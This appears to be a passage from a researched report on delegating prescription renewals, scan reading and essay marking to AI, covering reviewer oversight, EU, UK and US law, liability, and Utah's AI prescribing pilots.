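The clinic now has to find out which mistakes its own reviewers catch and help them catch more. The most direct way to get an independent opinion from reviewers is to have them decide the case before they see the machine's answer. This prevents the machine from influencing them and shows where the two disagree. It doesn't guarantee better decisions, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored slightly higher when the AI went first. It also takes as long as doing the work without a machine, so a clinic could reserve it for a random sample of cases and for those where a mistake would be most serious.

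For the remaining cases, the reviewer needs additional information to judge the machine's answer. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other.

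That is a useful gain from a simple change, although the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. The researchers also planted the errors. Other models may easily spot a planted error but share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green for the errors reviewers most need to catch. A recent blood result or a phone call to the patient is a more independent check.

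An explanation written by the machine is a poor substitute. Sánchez notes that an explanation produced after the fact may not match how the system reached its answer, and that a persuasive one can increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

The clinic can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting some. It would add invented renewal requests with known faults, such as a duplicate drug or a patient with failing kidneys, to the ordinary queue, and make sure the software cancels any that a reviewer approves. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons among the X-rays of real bags. The Pakistani trials and the mammogram experiment show that planted errors can reveal how people respond to bad advice, but they tested people in a single session rather than over months in a working clinic. The planted faults have to resemble the software's real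 errors, or the test will overestimate how many of those errors reviewers catch.

The clinic also needs to plant a fair number of errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors and the same observed catch rate, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%.

Reviewers need a minimum amount of time for each case. If reading a file properly takes two minutes, 40 renewals take 80 minutes, and a doctor with ten minutes can review only five. Disabling the approve button for two minutes won't make anyone read, so it is better to limit how many cases each reviewer receives in an hour and look into approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the file. Time alone is not enough, since the Pakistani physicians had plenty and still followed bad advice.

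Hospitals and schools should record every override and what happened next. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a reviewer who overrides 4% of decisions may be catching errors or creating new ones, and a rate near zero may mean that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. Someone without a stake in the answer should judge a sample of both overrides and approvals, since the errors reviewers missed are among the approvals. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the machine as a safety measure, but says the idea still needs testing.

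Totals can also expose a failure that no individual reviewer could see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

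Having staff handle some cases without the software would show whether their skills are slipping. The Polish study gives a reason to check, but neither it nor the Norwegian trial tested whether regular unaided work preserves skill. Sánchez's proposal to audit unaided performance is also untested. Unaided work also means worse care for patients, at least where the software helps. In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. For mammograms and essays, the institution can avoid this problem by using old cases with known answers. A radiologist could read fifty stored scans without the software every few months, and a teacher could mark a set of essays for which other teachers have already agreed the marks.

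Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop the system, and a way to do it that doesn't depend on persuading the vendor. The evidence for this comes from cases, not trials. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for hidden weapons, after it kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. That was fairly easy because the school was still testing it, the district could get its money back, and the school had kept its older walk-through detectors. A hospital that has let its night-time radiologists go can't switch off its software as easily, even if its reviewers have the formal authority to do so.

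## What the law allows and who answers for harm

The law reserves some medical acts to people, so a clinic may have to keep its reviewing doctors even if it finds that they add more errors than they remove. Prescribing is the clearest example. EU law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and British rules let only certain practitioners, such as doctors and specially trained nurses, prescribe restricted drugs. AP notes that US state and federal laws both limit prescribing to licensed professionals. US mammography rules also require each report to name the physician who interpreted the images, so a US hospital could not leave exams unread by a physician, as the AI strategy in the Córdoba trial did.

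Few laws reserve essay marking to people in the same way. Schools, and hospitals that want to delegate other tasks, have to check the rules on products, personal data and fair procedure, which differ considerably between the EU, the UK and the US.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or its use can be listed in Annex III.

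Most medical AI is classed as high-risk through the first route. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* cites software that looks for disease in scans and AI that controls the dose in an infusion pump. This route excludes simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Renewal software would probably be high-risk, because EU device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment. Annex III adds emergency triage and, as the European Commission's *Essential Services* explains, systems that decide who is eligible for essential public services. The Act sets no specific duties for a tool that only schedules appointments, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026).

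Education comes in through Annex III. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* sorts a long list of examples, including these.

| Treatment under the AI Act | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Proposing marks that count towards a final grade; deciding who is admitted; recommending a pupil's course level; watching for cheating during an exam |
| On the list but exempt | Averaging marks that teachers have given; checking an exam paper for ambiguous questions; flagging inconsistent marking for a person to investigate |
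| Outside the education category | Pronunciation practice that doesn't affect grades; checking homework for plagiarism; watching corridors for bullying |

Software that only advises a teacher can therefore be high-risk. The invented school's placement software would count whether it chose the students for the advanced maths class or only suggested them. A learning assistant also counts if teachers use its reports to decide final grades, so the same product can be high-risk in one school and not in another.

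Schools can also take on a manufacturer's duties by accident. Under Article 25, an institution that takes a system sold for another purpose and uses it for a high-risk one becomes its "provider", the Act's term for the maker. A head of department who uses a general chatbot to mark end-of-year exams could make the school responsible for producing technical documentation and managing risk, which it has no means of doing.

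Kieser and colleagues complain that the Act treats nearly all educational AI as high-risk, and that the paperwork will discourage people from making low-stakes tools that help pupils learn. The Commission's examples address much of this complaint, since they exclude many tools that only give pupils feedback from the high-risk category. Some of the other exclusions look odd. Gun-detection software like Baltimore County's would probably fall outside the education category unless it identified people by their faces or bodies, although its false alarm did more harm than most wrong marks. The Commission also exempts software that a supervisor uses to confirm a suspicion of cheating, reasoning that it improves on something a person has already done. But a supervisor who is unsure enough to use the software is also the most likely to be swayed by a report that sounds certain.

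### What makers and users must do

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee how they work and ensure that they are used as intended, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, though the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not prevent it.

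A system at A3 can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act if people can supervise it effectively, even if they don't approve each case. The Act by itself therefore doesn't forbid delegation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the main duties of "deployers", which include hospitals and schools. They must follow the maker's instructions and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and representative. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A hospital that held a nurse responsible for automated discharge plans without letting her change them would not meet this requirement. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, they must suspend it, which is practical only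 if they can still do the work another way.

These rules protect patients less than they protect pupils. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. This duty and the right to an explanation in Article 86 apply only to systems listed in Annex III. They cover a pupil whose essay is marked by software, whereas a patient whose scan is cleared by software that counts only as a medical device has to rely on data protection and medical law. Dennstädt and colleagues include an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights among a hospital's mandatory duties, but Article 27 requires one only for Annex III systems. A public school therefore needs an assessment for its marking software, but a public hospital may not need one for its scan reader.

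### The ban on reading emotions, and the new dates

The EU AI Act has forbidden schools to use AI to recognise emotions since 2 February 2025, with limited exceptions, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The exceptions cover medical and safety purposes. The ban applies to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it covers a camera that rates how bored each pupil looks but not software that detects when a pupil makes six mistakes in a row. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

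Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates in the original Act. Guides written before July 2026, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, give an outdated deadline of August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces |
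| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including admissions, marking and placement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products, including medical devices |

A triage system that is also a medical device could fit both of the last two rows, so a hospital would be safer planning for the earlier date. The details may still change for medical devices. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers don't have to meet both sets of requirements.

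The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Hospitals aren't ready either. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared.

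The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes critics who expect companies to rush risky products out before then. The final regulation applies the exemption to each type and model, so a company that has sold one unit by the deadline can keep selling identical ones. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in 2030. A private clinic could in theory keep an exempt system indefinitely, though software built on language models changes so often that the exemption may not last long. A buyer can write the high-risk requirements into the contract now so that they apply even to an exempt system.

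### When a score is already a decision

The EU's stricter limit on delegation is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and predates the AI Act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Under regulators' guidance, effects on access to health care and education can qualify. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the result.

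Hospitals also may not use health data in solely automated decisions unless the patient explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. A clinic could ask patients to consent to automated renewal, but consent must be freely given, and a patient who would otherwise wait six weeks for an appointment has little choice. State schools can seldom rely on consent because pupils are in no position to refuse, so they will usually need a law that authorises the decision.

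A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. Regulators expect that person to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider the relevant information. A doctor approving forty orders between appointments may not consider that information.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

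The case concerned credit, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily to a school that buys risk scores. If a counsellor uses a dropout score only as a reason to talk to a pupil, the score probably has too little effect to count as a decision. But if the school fills its advanced class from the top of a ranked list and staff almost never depart from it, the software's supplier may legally be making the decision, even if school policy gives teachers the last word. A school can get some idea of which situation it is in by recording how often staff depart from the score and what else they looked at. Its practice would be hard to defend if staff rarely departed from the score and there was no sign that they had consulted other information.

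The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in late 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on a position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has settled its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

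### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by machine as long as it tells the people affected and lets them make their case, contest the decision, and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

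The change helps schools more than hospitals, because the tighter restrictions still apply to sensitive data, including health records. A sixth-form college could let software allocate places on a course, with appeals to a person. A clinic would still need explicit consent or specific legal authority to let software refuse renewals based on patients' records.

Ofqual, which regulates public exams in England, published a policy in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work doesn't comply with its rules, which call for human judgement. Texas's arrangement, in which software alone scores most answers, would not comply. An exam board that wants to use AI as the sole marker should first ask Ofqual whether the policy has changed. Ofqual's objection is to a machine marking alone, so a board could have software check people's marks and send doubtful scripts to a second examiner. Ofqual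 doesn't regulate ordinary schoolwork, so a teacher in England who lets software mark a homework essay needs to satisfy only the school's policy and data protection law.

### Medicine and medical devices in the United States

In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. Software that makes medical decisions seems to be both a practitioner and a device. According to AP, the executives of Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first prescription chatbot, consider their product part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told AP that it had crossed into the FDA's area of authority. The executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

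In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images, which rules out software that reads mammograms. A tool that suggests prescription renewals to a doctor may qualify, but if the clinic then removes the doctor, the exemption no longer applies because nobody is left to review the recommendations.

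In practice the FDA has held back. An FDA spokesperson told AP that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, and AP reports that the agency intends to take a hands-off approach under the current administration. A hospital shouldn't treat this lack of intervention as approval, because a later administration could enforce the same law differently, and an injured patient's lawyer would point out that no regulator had examined the product.

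States can't waive federal rules. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists three that still apply whatever Utah agrees to: the federal prescription requirement, the Drug Enforcement Administration's rules on controlled drugs, and the FDA's power over devices. The prescription requirement complicates fully automated prescribing because the statute refers to a practitioner "licensed by law". The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, was meant to solve this by letting an AI count as a practitioner if its state and the FDA had both authorised it.

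The federal government is promoting medical AI, though it has been slow to regulate it. In *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns*, Jewett reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration was backing projects in which AI agents diagnose patients and prescribe treatment. Some officials worried that the projects were moving too fast and on too little evidence, and were uneasy about the influence of Silicon Valley investors. An accompanying summary singles out Vinod Khosla, a co-author of the JAMA argument for autonomous AI.

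Payment may matter as much as legal permission. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare proposed a new category called Software as a Medical Service, its first attempt to pay for clinical software separately rather than as part of another procedure. The law firm Holland & Knight counts 21 billing codes that would move to the category in 2027, including those for software that reads heart tracings or checks the retina for damage from diabetes. The firm still described the plan as a proposal in early November.

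Holland & Knight sees a mismatch in paying per use for a product that costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to run. As a hypothetical example, suppose a scan analysis costs $1 to run and Medicare pays $40 for it. Every thousand extra analyses would bring in $39,000 more than they cost to run, whether or not patients needed them. Companies paid this way would have a motive to provide too much care, unlike those in the WISeR pilot, which have a motive to refuse too much.

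### State limits on care and on refusals

Holland & Knight counts about 40 states that have passed laws on how far clinicians may use AI in care. Some require disclosure and a few forbid particular uses. In 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work.

Other laws deal with insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Texas and Arizona passed their own limits in 2025. These laws mostly leave insurers free to approve requests automatically, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may deprive the patient of treatment. When a clinic renews prescriptions, the dangerous mistake is a wrong approval, so a rule that lets software approve insurance requests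 isn't necessarily a good model for renewals.

State insurance laws also have large gaps, because they generally don't bind Original Medicare, which is federal, or employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. A patient in Arizona may therefore be protected by state law under one policy and by Medicare's own safeguards under another.

### A score that nobody could check

No rule like Article 22 applies to American schools, but public schools must respect the constitutional right to due process. In the leading case on algorithms, Houston's school district had rated teachers with software called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test scores, and used low ratings as grounds for dismissal. The software company treated its method as a trade secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores with the information available. The district had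 also told teachers that it couldn't readily fix a mistake in one person's score, because that would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim about fair procedure go to trial because teachers who might lose their jobs over a score had no meaningful way to make sure it had been calculated correctly. The judge rejected their other main constitutional claims, including the argument that the ratings were too irrational to use at all. The district settled that year and agreed not to fire teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

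The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it protected people with a legal interest in keeping their jobs. A pupil who disputes one essay mark has a much weaker claim, because American courts are reluctant to second-guess academic judgements. A pupil whom software kept from graduating might have a stronger case. Before buying such software, a district should ask whether the supplier will let an outsider recalculate a single pupil's score, and whether the district can correct one error without changing everyone else's results.

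The best-known school restrictions of 2026 cover what students may use. Education Week reported in September, in "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?", that New York City had announced a ban on students using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium covering all students. A ban on student use doesn't settle whether a teacher may have software mark essays or whether a district may score students for risk of dropping out, and older predictive software isn't generative AI. A parent who hears that schools have banned AI could easily assume that they don't use software to evaluate her child.

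### Tracing a harmful prescription

Suppose software renews an anti-inflammatory drug for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail, although a blood test three months earlier showed the problem. The drug makes the damage permanent. Who has to compensate her depends largely on where the test result got lost.

| What happened to the blood test | Who is most exposed | Her main argument |
|---|---|---|
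| The software received it and ignored it | Developer | The product was defective |
| The clinic never connected the laboratory's records | Clinic | It set up and supervised the software carelessly |
| The software flagged it and a doctor approved the renewal anyway | Doctor, and usually the doctor's employer | Ordinary medical negligence |

Several parties may share the blame, and the patient needs the logs to find out who was at fault. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short because the harm from a wrong renewal can take longer to appear. A clinic would do better to keep logs for as long as a patient has to bring a claim.

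Delegation changes who may be liable for harm. At A2 the approving doctor is the obvious defendant, even if the review was rushed. At A3 no doctor saw the case, so the claim shifts to the clinic that chose the arrangement and the company that built the software. American developers may also lose a defence. Courts have often held that a drug or device maker does enough by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on, but that reasoning is hard to apply when there is no doctor. Contracts can then shift the cost again, so a clinic that agrees to cover the developer's losses may end up paying for defects it had no way of finding.

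A regulator's permission doesn't remove liability for harm. Holland & Knight notes that Utah's waivers, for example, don't protect against lawsuits or change the standard of care.

European patients are about to get a stronger claim against developers. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must still show a defect, an injury and a link between them, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link where it seems likely. National law still governs claims over a clinic's own carelessness.

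### Tracing a wrong grade

If a fault in marking software gives a pupil zero for a good essay, as happened in Massachusetts, and she loses a university place as a result, the same three parties are involved. The developer's software failed, the school or testing authority released the mark, and a teacher may have entered it without reading the essay. But she will find it much harder to get compensation from any of them.

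American courts have generally refused to recognise claims for "educational malpractice", partly because so many things affect how a pupil does. The new European directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a lost university place falls outside it. A European pupil could seek compensation under the GDPR if the school broke Article 22, but she would have to show that the breach had harmed her.

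A pupil given a wrong grade needs it corrected in time. American pupils and their parents have a federal right to ask a school to amend inaccurate records, which helps if a mark was wrongly calculated or recorded but not if it was merely harsh. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that exam answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so candidates can ask to see them. Neither right helps much if the answer comes after the university has filled its places. A school that delegates marking should therefore set a re-marking deadline that falls before any decision that depends on the grade. It should also have the supplier agree to pay for re-marking everyone affected by a fault, including pupils who never complained.

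### Licensing the machine

Some people want to replace the division between practising medicine and making a device because it fits autonomous software so badly. In May 2026 the health policy researchers Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed licensing clinical AI the way doctors are licensed. AP reports that bills in Iowa, Idaho and other states would create licences for AI medical services, and that many of them are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, told AP that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

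Licensing software as states license doctors has real attractions. The FDA usually examines a device for a stated use, which suits a scan reader better than a chatbot that patients can ask about anything. Doctors take exams, work under supervision, practise within a field and can lose their licence for bad conduct. If states did the same for software, they would check its competence before patients relied on it and could stop its use afterwards. A licence might also satisfy the federal requirement that only a practitioner "licensed by law" can prescribe, although a federal court wouldn't have to accept a state's decision to call software a practitioner.

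The analogy with licensing doctors fails in several ways, though. A medical board can learn something about a doctor from an exam because someone who can reason through a difficult case can usually manage an easy one and knows when to call for help. Software may pass the exam and then fail on a simple case with a missing blood test. Developers can also replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little in the month after qualifying. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version doing particular tasks, with a new test after any significant change, which would make it much like device regulation.

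Discipline is another weak point. The threat of losing a licence works on doctors because they have a career to protect. Software has no career, so the penalty would have to fall on the company. Regulators could also be reluctant to suspend a system, because doing so might leave a million patients without prescription renewals on the same morning, while suspending one careless doctor inconveniences a few hundred.

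People also disagree about who should grant the licence. Medical boards know what safe practice looks like, and eleven members of Utah's board asked the state to halt its first pilot. But their members are mostly doctors, and Cicero's Adam Meier attributes the resistance to medical AI mainly to doctors' economic fears. An office set up to attract technology companies has the opposite bias. If each of the fifty states issued its own licence, companies would also have a reason to start wherever the test was easiest, much as AP expects them to expand now through states with different rules.

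Licensing a machine to prescribe wouldn't by itself compensate the patients it harmed. Doctors who harm patients usually have insurance, but a small software company may have neither insurance nor money. A state that licensed such a machine would need to make the company carry enough insurance to cover the same error happening to thousands of patients at once. Insurers of individual doctors have never had to price that risk.

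## Handing over authority in stages and taking it back

A state that lets a machine prescribe must decide when doctors may stop checking its work. Utah reduces their oversight in stages. Doctors first approve every prescription, then review prescriptions after the software sends them, and finally review only a sample. The state can move a system back a stage or end its pilot. How well this approach works depends on the evidence the state requires before each step.

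### Utah's first renewal pilot

Doctronic's chatbot went live in January 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it could renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled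 substance. The patient and the pharmacist can each ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

Under the original terms, a doctor had to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every renewal after the software had sent it. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. On Liu and Liu's scale, the first phase is A2 and the other two are A3.

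In the first phase of Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot, a doctor approved every renewal. Later phases would allow renewals without that approval, but some early coverage gave the impression that no doctor was involved from the start. *Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Could Inform Policy* (Ghosh and Godfrey, 2026) described a system that renews prescriptions "without direct physician involvement". The mistake is understandable, because the state's own announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), called the system autonomous and didn't mention the doctor's review.

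The state has since made the first phase harder to leave. According to the policy office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the requirement was once 250 prescriptions in total and is now 250 for each group of drugs. The office must also approve each move. The published drug list has at least nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list moves on. This is an improvement, because doctors learn little about antidepressant renewals from checking 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets. But common drugs will still dominate each group. The cardiovascular group could reach 250 almost entirely with lisinopril and atorvastatin, and include hardly any renewals of a less common drug such as hydralazine.

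### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results Utah published in May 2026 from the pilot's first five months. The table applies the percentages from this small sample to 1,000 requests.

| | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal (72%) | 655 | 65 |
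| Software passed the case to a doctor (28%) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 cases matter most for safety because, without a doctor, the software would have renewed them against the doctor's first view. They are 9% of the renewals the software recommended, or about 6.5% of all requests. The doctors wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, but hadn't refused outright. A second doctor who reviewed the same cases usually thought the renewal was fine. Neither doctor approved 22 of the 1,000 requests, or about 3% of the recommended renewals.

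In a presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, the state said that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another. If so, a doctor's objection doesn't prove that the software was wrong. But disagreements with the software may still be more serious. Two doctors may differ over whether a blood test from eight months ago is recent enough, while the software may miss a failing kidney.

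The second review was also one-sided, because it covered only the objections. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 agreed renewals and questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in doubt. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss something it hadn't asked about.

The state has started an independent evaluation, which should help with the first of these problems. An early update, the policy office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, and the disagreements up to then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It may therefore have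 to decide whether to reduce review before it knows how much the service helps patients.

The 87 cases in the bottom row are requests that the software sent to doctors, who thought it could have renewed them itself. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's policy office considers overcaution appropriate in a new system. Tuning would also weaken the evidence collected so far, because the new version would approve some requests that the earlier one would have sent to a doctor. The count towards 250 should start again after such a change.

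### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Stanford Law School's article adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. Patients could miss those checks even if the system renewed every prescription correctly.

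The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer to a call for immediate suspension, but it is less convincing about the later phases, when nobody would reassess patients before they received the drug.

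The objection led to changes. The policy office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. The office decided against a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their health record or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

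The office argued, in part, that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a record matters most. But the same memorandum cites kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins as reasons to want a record, and Doctronic's list includes metformin and several statins. A patient who declines both options could therefore renew metformin without anyone seeing her latest kidney result.

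The office also proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a doctor. They would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and the headache drug butalbital came off the list. The office wanted Doctronic to delete a claim in its terms of service that it couldn't be liable for malpractice, and to stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200.

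Outside clinicians had passed flecainide in an earlier review, so asking the boards of medicine and pharmacy was clearly worthwhile. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards.

The pilot was still in its first phase when AP reported on it in July, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026. An extension isn't automatic, so the state has to decide whether the evidence justifies one.

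### Numerical conditions for moving on

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no figure it must reach. Utah's other prescribing pilots have firmer conditions. Legion Health, which handles refills of psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement in the first phase and more than 99% in the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

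Nolla Health's app, which launched in Utah on 5 October 2026, goes further than renewals because it starts treatment. An adult with mild or moderate acne photographs her face and answers questions about her health. The app scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). It must block the prescription or pass the patient to a doctor if it finds any of its hard stops, which include pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne, organ impairment and being under 18.

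| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before sending | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two doctors on each case |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |
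| Agreement required to move on | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Accounts of Nolla's second stage differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives 500 patients, perhaps counting the first 100, and daily reviews, while the state's own description and HealthDay both give weekly reviews. Doctors need to review a prescription before a mistake can do harm, so a week's delay is tolerable for a cream that may redden the skin but far too long for a blood thinner.

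The required percentages mean little until the state defines agreement. Doctronic's 91% would fail Nolla's test, but the 97% reached by counting a second doctor's approval as agreement would pass it. Agreement was only about 85% when the cases that the software passed on are included. None of these figures would meet Legion's condition.

Requiring very high agreement between software and doctors can also reward careless review. If two doctors working independently agree on 90% of cases, software can't reach 98% agreement with them unless its cases are much easier or the doctors tend to accept its answers. A better test is to have two doctors decide each case without seeing the software's answer, then compare how often the software agrees with each doctor to how often the doctors agree with each other.

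Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews, so its figures will depend less on the company's own staff than Doctronic's early data did. The state approved two more pilots at about the same time. Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans, and August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* reports that August AI's agreement reflects lessons from Doctronic, including outside evaluation and better access to health records.

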